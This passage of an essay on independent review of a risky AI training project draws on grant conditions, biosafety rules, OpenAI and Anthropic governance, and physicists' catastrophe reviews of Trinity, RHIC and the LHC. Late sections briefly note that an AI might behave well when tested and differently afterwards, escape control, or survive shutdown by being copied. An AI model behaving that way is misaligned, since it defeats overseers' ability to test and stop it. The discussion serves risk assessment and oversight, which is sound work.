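Funders in other fields have long refused to pay for some research until people outside the project have examined it. Some studies need review by an institutional review board, which protects human subjects. Under the American law in OpenJurist's *42 USC 289a1*, the health secretary cannot fund such a study unless a majority of the board recommends it. The EU's Horizon 2020 programme went further and reviewed the ethics of every proposal in line for funding, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. At least two outside experts screened the proposals that raised concerns.

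American institutional review boards would not review the inventor's experiment, because it has no human subjects. Federal rules also tell them not to consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes how Stanford University tried to fill this gap with its Ethics and Society Review. Applicants for funding from the university's AI institute had to write a statement of the risks to society and how they would address them. After the institute chose the proposals it wanted to fund, at least two academics from different fields read each one and scored their level of concern from 1 to 5. The institute released no money until the researchers had completed the process.

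In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked for a response on all six large grants and ten of the small ones, and three of the small ones went back more than once. It eventually supported all 41. Researchers from 23 of the seed projects answered a survey, and 58 percent of them said the review had influenced their design. By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), and deliberate misuse had come up in 61 percent of the institute's projects.

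Stanford's condition required only that researchers finish the process, and the institute could still fund a project that the panel had advised against. The panel never issued a final refusal, but that record is hard to interpret because it meant to coach researchers rather than block them. It may have improved every project or let a bad one through. A team planning a workplace stress sensor satisfied the panel partly by promising to explain its privacy protections in every paper. A similar promise would not help the inventor, because publishing more papers would make the problem worse.

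The review did better with a team designing software to predict which new chemicals are toxic, which somebody could also use to look for poisons. The team offered to publish the proper uses and monitor users, and the panel urged it to do more. The researchers then consulted officials, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel for help.

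### How the United States used money to control biology

The longest record of such conditions comes from biology. Scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the dangers of combining DNA from different organisms, known as recombinant DNA research. Sixteen months later, in June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules for this research. The rules banned some experiments, set containment levels for others, and required universities to set up local safety committees. An institution that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to follow the rules in all such research, including projects funded by others.

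The NIH could punish violations of its rules by withdrawing funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put altered genes into two patients in Italy and Israel without his university's approval. He lost several federal grants. A private company with no federal money could not be punished this way, and the rules were voluntary for companies. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that applied the NIH rules to everyone in the city, including companies.

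In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or help them spread between mammals. It asked researchers who already had public or private funding to pause voluntarily. The NIH halted 21 projects and later let ten of them continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began sending the riskiest proposals to a panel of officials before deciding whether to fund them.

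The government has replaced that system twice, most recently in July 2026. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that the new policy bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", at home or abroad. The older rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens, while the new policy covers any biological agent if an experiment has a substantial risk of, for example, making it more transmissible or resistant to treatment, with serious consequences for society. Borderline projects can get money only after reviews by the institution, the government and an independent third-party body. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

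Scientists disagree about the policy. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will make it harder to tell which studies the government will support. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson likes the broad wording because no list can cover everything researchers might do. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), he reads the policy as generally exempting work done entirely on a computer, unless it involves a foreign body on the government's list of concern.

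### People who refuse the money

A researcher can avoid the review that all these conditions require by not taking the money. This weakness matters less in biology, where dangerous work usually needs a specialised laboratory, and many of the people who can run one are employed by institutions that depend on federal grants. The July 2026 policy also requires these institutions to monitor some research that receives no federal money.

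AI research depends far less on public money. An inventor who dislikes a charity's terms can approach an investor, a company or a rich friend instead. The unilateralist's curse therefore applies to funders too, since the work can go ahead if just one of them agrees to fund it, even if the others think it too dangerous.

No funder can fix this alone, but a funder can attach conditions to the recipient as well as to the project, as the NIH does. For example, an inventor who accepts $80,000 for a replication could promise to get outside review before using the method to train any larger model, whoever pays for the training.

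### A term sheet for the running example

A term sheet is a short summary of a deal that lawyers later turn into a contract. The closest precedent among AI safety funders is Foresight, which pays some large grants in instalments, each dependent on agreed milestones. Those milestones measure progress, but the inventor's terms also need to allow for a project that should stop even though it is succeeding. The sums below are illustrative.

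| Clause | Terms | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| First payment | A second laboratory, which the reviewers choose, tries to repeat the results | $80,000 |
| Reviewers | Three people serve for two years, and neither the funder nor the inventor can dismiss them | $150,000, set aside at the start |
| Second payment | A neutral firm holds the money and releases it in two parts, each after the reviewers approve | $3.5 million |
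| Publication | Nobody releases the method, code or weights without the reviewers' written consent, but anyone may warn a government | None |
| Sale | For five years, the inventor may sell or license the method only to a buyer who accepts the same terms | None |
| Stopping | Work ends if the result fails to repeat, if the compute saving falls below tenfold, or if the reviewers have not approved the next stage within six months | $60,000 for the inventor |

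The funder initially commits only the first $290,000, not the second payment. That is a large grant for EA Funds or Foresight, but within the range both describe. The $3.5 million would have to come from a larger funder or several funders together.

The first payment is $80,000. Repeating the tests at four model sizes costs $15,150, and running the comparison that the inventor skipped at 1 billion parameters costs $25,000. An engineer's time costs $30,000, and the remaining $9,850 covers security and legal work. The laboratory must have no prospect of working on the large run, or it will have a reason to report good news.

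A successful replication also weakens the funder's position, because the inventor can take the much better evidence to an investor who offers $3.5 million with no review. Repaying the $80,000 would take about 2 percent of the new money. The promises therefore have to take effect with the first payment and continue even if the inventor declines the second. Even then, a court may struggle to set damages for a broken promise, and a lawsuit may come too late to stop a 35-day training run.

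A reviewer whom the funder can dismiss will find it hard to refuse a project the funder wants. Under these terms, the reviewers get their fees whatever they decide, and only an arbitrator can remove them, for fraud, incapacity or a hidden conflict of interest. They might still favor a funder who could hire them again. A worse problem is that two parties to a contract can normally change it whenever both agree, so the inventor and the funder could delete the review clause if they both became impatient. The reviewers should therefore sign the contract too, with a right to block amendments, and part of the $150,000 should be available for a lawyer.

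The reviewers' first approval releases the second payment, $1 million. Of this, $150,000 would pay for three runs each of the new method and the baseline at 10 billion parameters, and $225,000 for one run at 30 billion. The other $625,000 would cover staff, security and failed runs. Their second approval releases $2.5 million for the large run.

Holding back money does little if the inventor can get it elsewhere. The intermediate models are cheap enough that somebody with a valuable house could borrow $225,000 and train the 30-billion-parameter model without telling anyone. The contract should therefore limit the size of any model the inventor trains with the method, whoever pays for it, as well as how the inventor uses the grant. The reviewers can check the grant's accounts, but they may never hear about chips the inventor rents privately.

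**Publication.** By this stage, seven people besides the inventor might know the method: the first researcher to repeat the result, the second laboratory's engineer, three reviewers and two of the funder's advisers. At the 5 percent risk per person used earlier, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 30 percent. Telling fewer advisers would reduce this risk more than a stricter publication clause would. The clause should let anyone publish the finding if the method turns out not to work, because secrecy would then only spare the inventor embarrassment.

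**Sale.** A company can avoid a restriction on selling the method by hiring its inventor. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up, and paid to license its models without buying the company. The restriction could also forbid the inventor from using the method for an employer, but a ban on working for any AI company would probably fail in California, where most such agreements are void. To enforce the narrower ban, a court would have to decide whether the inventor's new work used the old method or only general skill, and the evidence would be on the employer's computers.

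**Stopping.** The tenfold limit comes from a comparison with GPT-4. With a tenfold saving, the large run would be equivalent to a standard run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, fewer than GPT-4 needed. Such a model would be an achievement for one person but very unlikely to be AGI. The inventor and funder need to agree in advance how many runs count.

The inventor also needs an income if a worrying result stops the work. At $10,000 a month, losing a year's work would cost the inventor $120,000, which is a strong reason to hide such a result. Six months' pay after a halt would halve that loss. The payment could tempt someone to stop early, but a needless halt does much less harm than a concealed danger. If the reviewers don't answer, the rule treats their silence as a refusal, because otherwise an impatient inventor could go ahead just by waiting.

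### How OpenAI's structure changed

AI companies have made similar promises with far more money at stake. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it set up a commercial arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in and kept the nonprofit's board in charge, so that the mission would come before profit.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but the staff could take their knowledge to another company with plenty of chips. The inventor's reviewers would have the same problem on a smaller scale, because an inventor who left would take the method along.

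OpenAI later planned to free the commercial company from the nonprofit's control. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, reports that OpenAI had to restructure by the end of 2025 to get all of a $40 billion investment led by SoftBank. These investors made the full sum conditional on loosening a restraint, whereas the inventor's term sheet is meant to restrain the work. More than 30 people, including nine former employees and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would become stronger and that the changes would let the wider public benefit from AI.

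The attorneys general could act because OpenAI's assets belonged to a charity, and state law requires a charity to use its assets for its stated purpose. In May 2025, after talking to both offices, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. The restructuring that October gave the nonprofit about 26 percent of the new company and the right to appoint its directors. The nonprofit's safety committee kept the power to halt a release, but the restructuring removed the limit on investors' profits. The outcome was a compromise, but the nonprofit would probably have had less power if OpenAI had not needed the approval of both attorneys general.

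### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh the public good against profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the founders thought this was not enough because the law gives the public no way to hold those directors to account. Anthropic therefore created a trust to choose some of the directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the special shares that let the trustees elect a growing number of directors.

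In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, set out the new structure:

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | At most 49.9 percent of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few matters |
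| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | No vote, except where the law requires one |
| T | The trust | Election of a majority of the board |

The structure gives outside investors very little control. Anthropic warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. Amazon and Google invested huge sums and hold mostly non-voting shares, so a company that investors are eager to own can raise money without giving up control. The inventor, with only one small model and an extrapolation, has much less bargaining power.

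It is less clear that anyone can restrain the founders. Their single F share carries a majority of the general vote until the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The trust can elect and remove its own directors, but it has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. Its directors could normally do so if they had enough votes on the board.

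A vacancy can temporarily remove even a guaranteed majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examines the rules in force shortly before the filing. The board had seven seats, four of them for the trust, but one of the trust's seats was empty. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust would therefore have lost a vote that split along these lines until it filled the seat. The inventor's contract should cover the resignation of any of the three reviewers, and the safest rule is that no money moves until the others have found a replacement.

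The agreement that governs the trust is also secret. loops found no provision in the company's public charter letting shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any way of dissolving it must be in the private agreement. Outsiders cannot judge how strong a restraint is without knowing who can remove it. Mowshowitz adds that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its four current trustees include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, who may be excellent at choosing directors but unable to judge a training run.

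The inventor could combine parts of both structures. A nonprofit would own the method, which would give a state attorney general some power over its use. The reviewers would hold one special share in the company that does the work, and the company would need their consent to train a larger model, sell the method or change its rules. The legal fees might exceed the $80,000 for the replication, and the nonprofit would have to tell the attorney general enough to make supervision possible. The inventor could still resign and start again with another funder.

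## How outside scientists reviewed earlier experiments feared to be catastrophic

The inventor's term sheet would let three reviewers block the large run. Physicists had no such power in three well-documented reviews of whether an experiment might destroy the world. The reviews concerned the first atomic explosion, a collider on Long Island and the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Each time, the organisation that wanted the experiment chose the reviewers and kept the final decision. Biology funders, by contrast, can stop an experiment by withholding money. All three reviews found the experiment safe, and nothing since has contradicted that conclusion, although some of the reasoning behind it was wrong.

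### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the bomb started enough of these reactions to set off more in the next layer of air, the fire might spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, went to warn his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, did the calculations. He recalled in an interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and quickly convinced Teller.

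The calculation compares two rates. The fire can spread only if, in each new layer of air,

energy released by fusion > energy lost as radiation

Fusion gives its energy first to nuclei, which pass some of it to electrons by colliding with them. The fast electrons then give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it, so the air loses that energy. Heating the air speeds up both the fusion and the energy loss, so the physicists had to compare the two rates over a wide range of temperatures.

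Emil Konopinski studied in detail at Los Alamos whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and in August 1946 he, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote a report on the question. Where they were uncertain, they assumed the worst. For example, nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed that every direct hit at high energy would cause a reaction. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, according to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

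The margin became uncomfortably small at around 100 billion degrees. But a bomb would have to heat a sphere of air about 57 metres in radius to that temperature, because the particles from the reactions would escape a smaller sphere before heating it. By the report's figures, this would take the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of bomb material, compared with about 50 kilograms in the Hiroshima bomb.

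Bethe (1946) gave the public a simpler comparison. A bomb heats the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, whereas the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million. Stars contain the same elements, yet their nuclear reactions take millions of years to use up the fuel. Bethe treated this only as supporting evidence, because astronomers could only calculate the temperatures inside stars. His main argument relied on a well-tested theory of how nuclei react at low energies. He added that physicists would need to repeat the analysis before testing any improved bomb.

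The 1946 report came a year after the first test. Bethe said earlier calculations had already settled the question, but Konopinski and his co-authors were less sure. They mentioned a "distant" chance that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In October 1945, Teller had written to Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the conclusions relied on longer extrapolations.

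The best-known number from this episode probably did not come from a calculation. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported in a magazine that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Horgan's version is one in three million, about a ninth as large. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) points out that the 1946 report contains no probability and no basis for deriving one. When Kent asked about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

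Bethe had earlier said that Buck completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* casts doubt on how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. However, Kent thinks Compton would have corrected such a damaging statement if it had been false. If Compton did say it, the statement shows what risk he was willing to accept but isn't evidence of the actual risk.

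Everyone who checked the calculation worked for the bomb project, and the government kept the report secret until 1973. But Teller raised the problem three years before the test, when a finding of danger could still have changed the whole project. The inventor can likewise still change plans before renting the chips for the large run.

### The collider at Brookhaven

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Walter Wagner wrote to *Scientific American* to ask whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but mentioned another possibility, particles called strangelets, though he called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) describes how this attempt to reassure readers set off a new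 scare.

Ordinary nuclei are made of particles called up and down quarks, and a strangelet would contain strange quarks as well. If this kind of matter were more stable than ordinary matter and the strangelet had a negative charge, it would attract and absorb nuclei. It might keep growing until it had converted the whole Earth.

Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek to review the danger. None of them worked at Brookhaven, but all were physicists in related fields, and Wilczek had already given his opinion in print. They reported to Marburger, who could have delayed the start. In their report, dated 28 September 1999, they found no reason to delay it.

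The reviewers relied mainly on theory. In the revised version of *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argue that a disaster would require four unlikely things to be true. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough, they would need a negative charge, and the collider would have to be able to make them. The last condition is especially doubtful, because strangelets are cold and dense while the collisions are extremely hot. A generous estimate put the chance of making a typical strangelet during the collider's ten-year life at about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

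The reviewers also used a cosmic-ray argument, which depends much less on theories about strangelets. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, some of them heavy nuclei. The reviewers estimated that iron nuclei from space have hit iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times at energies similar to those of an older Brookhaven machine. Experimenters expected RHIC to produce only about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions. If such collisions readily made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would have turned into strange matter long ago.

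Cosmic rays hitting the Moon are an imperfect comparison for RHIC's collisions because the Moon is a stationary target, so any strangelet they make keeps moving fast and may break up before it stops. RHIC's beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. Gold is also much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and RHIC's energies were higher than those of most cosmic rays. The Moon's survival therefore gives very different limits on the risk, depending on which collisions count as similar enough.

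Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, physicists at CERN, the European laboratory that was building the Large Hadron Collider, based their argument on stars instead. If cosmic rays colliding with each other in space left a strangelet nearly at rest, the strangelet would eventually end up in a new star and destroy it in something like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, which limits how often this can happen. The argument fails if strangelets survive long enough to be dangerous on Earth but decay before they reach a star.

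The table gives the limits for ten years of running RHIC. The last column multiplies each limit by the 6 billion people then alive, as Kent later did for some of the limits.

| Evidence | Highest risk it allows | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron collisions at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Stars, gold collisions at RHIC's energies | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Moon, gold hitting iron at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
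| Moon, iron collisions at RHIC's energies | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Moon, gold hitting iron at RHIC's energies | No useful limit | No useful limit |

These are upper limits, so the true risk could be zero in every row. Jaffe and colleagues thought the first row was the fairest comparison because they expected strangelets to be easier to make at lower energies.

### Kent's criticism of the Brookhaven review

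Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, found new ways in which the cosmic-ray limits could fail. But in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), he also says that these flaws do not affect the theoretical case for safety. The main criticism, in the 2003 paper, was that the reviewers had not properly considered how small the risk needed to be.

In the first version of their report, Busza and his colleagues wrote that even their weaker limits left "a comfortable margin of error", although one of those limits at the time showed only that the chance of destroying the Earth was below 1 in 10,000. The CERN physicists claimed that their limit made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their limit was 2 × 10⁻⁸ for every ten years of running, which adds up to 1 over 500 million years, so their evidence was consistent with a high chance of destroying the Earth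 at some point in that time.

Kent argued that society should treat a small chance of killing everyone as at least as bad as certainly killing the expected number of people. Nobody would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, so an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe that allows 120 expected deaths is not reassuring by itself. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. That objection is weak, because officials routinely weigh a risk by both its probability and the number of people harmed.

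Kent compared the risk with the limit in British rules for nuclear waste, which were meant to keep the chance of accidents that would typically kill a few people below one in a million a year. An equally strict limit for an accident that would kill 6 billion people would be about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. The CERN physicists' limit works out at 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, two million times higher. Kent estimated that the limit should be 10⁻²² a year if future generations count as much as people alive today.

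Some physicists preferred to compare the risk with that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Kent put at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ a year. They considered an experiment acceptable if it added less danger than nature already does. Kent replied that an unavoidable risk does not justify an avoidable one, just as the owners of a factory that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend it by saying that many more die naturally. A better objection is that Kent's strict limit leaves out the benefits of research, some of which might save lives. Kent partly accepted this but noted that Brookhaven had argued that the risk was negligible, rather than that the benefits justified it.

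After Kent complained, the Brookhaven reviewers removed their reassuring descriptions of the limits. In the revised paper, they again rely on the theory and decline to say what risk would be acceptable. This was reasonable for physicists who were not experts on risk, but someone still had to decide. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven did not seek new approval based on the revised case, and in April 2003 its website still offered the original.

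Kent did not show that RHIC was dangerous, and thought the risk might well be zero. But his complaint about procedure was fair. He wanted people, including experts with no stake in the experiment, to agree on an acceptable level of risk before it began. Otherwise, the people running the experiment choose the reviewers, and those reviewers decide how much risk is acceptable.

The physicist Francesco Calogero had similar worries. In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, Johnson (2016) quotes him as finding many colleagues more concerned with the public-relations effect of what they said than with complete objectivity. Johnson also notes that a delay at Brookhaven might have helped CERN, yet CERN's physicists defended RHIC. But CERN was planning similar collisions, so it had its own reason to want people to think them safe.

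### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was much more powerful than RHIC, and the main fear this time was black holes. CERN's management commissioned a safety study, published in 2003, from what it called independent experts. It commissioned an update in 2008, shortly before the LHC started. The update, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), had five authors, four from CERN's theory division and one from the Russian Academy of Sciences.

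They again began with cosmic rays. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have hit the Earth, and about 10¹⁷ collisions would occur in each of the collider's two largest detectors. Cosmic rays had therefore already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth and about a billion on the Sun.

The safety case for black holes needed more work, partly because the theory had changed. In 1999 Wilczek had argued that colliders could not make black holes. Some physicists later proposed that space has extra dimensions, which might make gravity strong enough at tiny distances for the LHC to create black holes. Theory predicted that these would evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed it. Other physicists had suggested using black holes from colliders to test whether it happens. Relying only on the prediction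 that black holes evaporate to show that the test was safe would have been circular.

Ellis and colleagues therefore considered black holes that do not evaporate. Those with an electric charge would stop inside the Earth even if a cosmic ray made them, so the Earth's survival is good evidence that they are harmless. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray could fly straight through the Earth, while a slower one from the LHC might stay. The reviewers therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. If these black holes could grow quickly enough to threaten the Earth, they would have destroyed such stars long ago.

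The obvious criticism is that CERN employees were judging CERN's machine. One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, had also co-written the detailed black-hole study the review relied on. According to Johnson, Mangano told a conference in Oxford that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place". Someone who believes that has a reason to avoid raising doubts, even if they think the machine is safe.

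CERN could reply that it had asked its Scientific Policy Committee, made up of outside scientists, to examine the review, and that the committee endorsed it. The arguments were also public, so any critic could check them against astronomical data. This is a good answer to the charge that CERN hid a flaw, but a weaker answer to Kent, since another group of physicists may share the same assumptions and the same idea of an acceptable risk.

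CERN could still have stopped the experiment by not turning the collider on, but by June 2008 the machine was nearly complete, and Johnson puts the cost of its hardware at about $10 billion. The reviewers had no power to halt the project. Wagner and another critic asked a federal court in Hawaii to do so, but the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether the collider was safe.

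### The chance that the review is wrong

At the Oxford conference, Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at less than 10⁻⁴⁰, as Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, reports. Nobody can be that sure that they have not made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the chance of disaster only if its argument is sound. Anyone who has to make a decision should also allow for an error in the argument:

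P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report estimates the risk of disaster at one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. Suppose the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. The first part of the formula comes to almost 10⁻⁹, and the second to 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁶. The total risk is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

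The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. One study that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. The CERN physicists' strangelet calculation had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent.

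Ord and colleagues distinguish between errors of theory, modelling and arithmetic. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was an error of theory, because nobody then knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory but left an important reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model, so the explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The laboratory that designed the bomb had earlier shown that the atmosphere would not burn, though that calculation had a much larger margin for error.

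The RHIC review also contained a flaw that nobody noticed before the collider started. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed and still found a risk below 10⁻¹² a year, which supported the review's conclusion.

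The hardest number to choose is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. In the example above, lowering it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million brings the total probability of disaster down to about 2 × 10⁻⁹, only twice the report's figure. Jaffe and colleagues had similarly said that a flaw in the cosmic-ray argument would not make strangelets any more likely. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody really knows this number for the LHC, but say that anyone who wants to use a tiny value should have to argue for it.

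They illustrate this by supposing that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. Even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified such a low figure and that the 2008 review should not be the final word.

The formula can also be applied to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that their method is wrong and the report's 10⁻⁹ is right, the combined estimate is still about 10⁻⁷. Another objection is that nobody can prove it is safe to drop a pencil, so the argument might forbid everything. They reply that because there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, not dropping it is just as likely to cause a disaster.

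A second, independent argument helps a lot. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. The LHC review partly worked this way, because the evidence from dense stars still applied even if black holes did not evaporate. Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that a "red team" look for dangers while a "blue team" makes a neutral assessment. An inventor could arrange both before spending $2.5 million.

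### Why an untested AI design is harder to review

Something like the physicists' experiments had already happened in nature, but the training of a 100-billion-parameter model never has. The closest precedents are the models companies already run. If the inventor's method only makes ordinary training 100 times more efficient, the large run would still be equivalent to less than a quarter of Grok 4's, so the large model would probably be no more dangerous than models already in use. If the method produces a different kind of mind, existing models provide little evidence about whether it is safe.

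The physicists also had well-tested theories, so Bethe could use nuclear theory to work out what happens at energies below those of ordinary laboratory experiments. The inventor has to extrapolate upwards from small models, and no theory gives the size at which a model becomes able to escape control. Konopinski could assume the worst about one unknown number for nitrogen, but the inventor's reviewers cannot do the same because nobody has an equation to put such a number into.

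Nitrogen nuclei also behave the same whether or not they are being tested, but a capable AI model might behave well during a test and differently afterwards, so passing is weaker evidence that it is safe. Physicists can switch off a collider, but shutting down a finished model might not stop it, because somebody could have copied it to run elsewhere.

The same formula applies to an AI review, but with much larger probabilities. Suppose reviewers put the risk that the inventor's 100-billion-parameter model causes a disaster at 1 in 10,000. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that their argument is flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of disaster if it is flawed, the total risk is about 1 in 900. These numbers are invented, and nobody could defend them as precisely as the physicists defended theirs. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people still have to work with rough expert judgements when they cannot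 avoid a choice, and that the claimed chances of an AI disaster are far from tiny. An AI review may therefore not get anywhere near Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and the reviewers would have to decide whether the large run is worth a risk that no physicist would have accepted for a collider.

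## Arranging an outside review and a first test

Several organisations test AI models for dangerous abilities, but they mostly work with large developers, and none appears to offer reviews to private individuals. The inventor will probably have to assemble a panel of willing specialists and hire an evaluator for the hardest tests. The work should proceed in steps small enough that the panel can stop it before anything dangerous exists.

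### Who could review the model

The UK AI Security Institute is the most approachable government body. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* invites potential research collaborators to get in touch. But the institute cannot test everything. In 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it said it chose models by their likely risk, judged partly from training compute, and by how accessible they would be (AI Safety Institute, 2024). The inventor's prototype would rank near the bottom on both. In the first email, the inventor could point out that the new method would make training compute a poor guide to risk.

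The American centre, CAISI, works through voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026, NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. NIST says the centre's tasks also include making agreements with private evaluators, so an evaluator the inventor hires may already have a contact there.

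METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. According to METR's *Updates*, donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, so the inventor's money would make little difference. Its staff might be more interested in a surprising result that somebody else has already repeated.

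Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, which is when an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It is probably the easiest of these organisations to hire, because it charges for its work. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (Apollo Research, 2025) rules out any payment that depends on the result. Apollo also runs an experiment only if the benefits clearly outweigh the harms, so it might agree to test a finished model but refuse to help train a larger one. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation and starting a team to build safety products (Apollo Research, 2026).

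| Reviewer | Way in for an individual | Access it gets or wants | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | An invitation to research collaborators | Models before and after release | The British government |
| CAISI | A form for jobs and collaboration | Models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | The US government |
| METR | None advertised | Unreleased models; for investigations, also records and staff | Donors; AI companies give free use of their models |
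| Apollo Research | A commercial contract | The same access as an employee | The client, at market rates |
| University group | A researcher who is interested | Whatever they agree | A grant or the inventor's funder |

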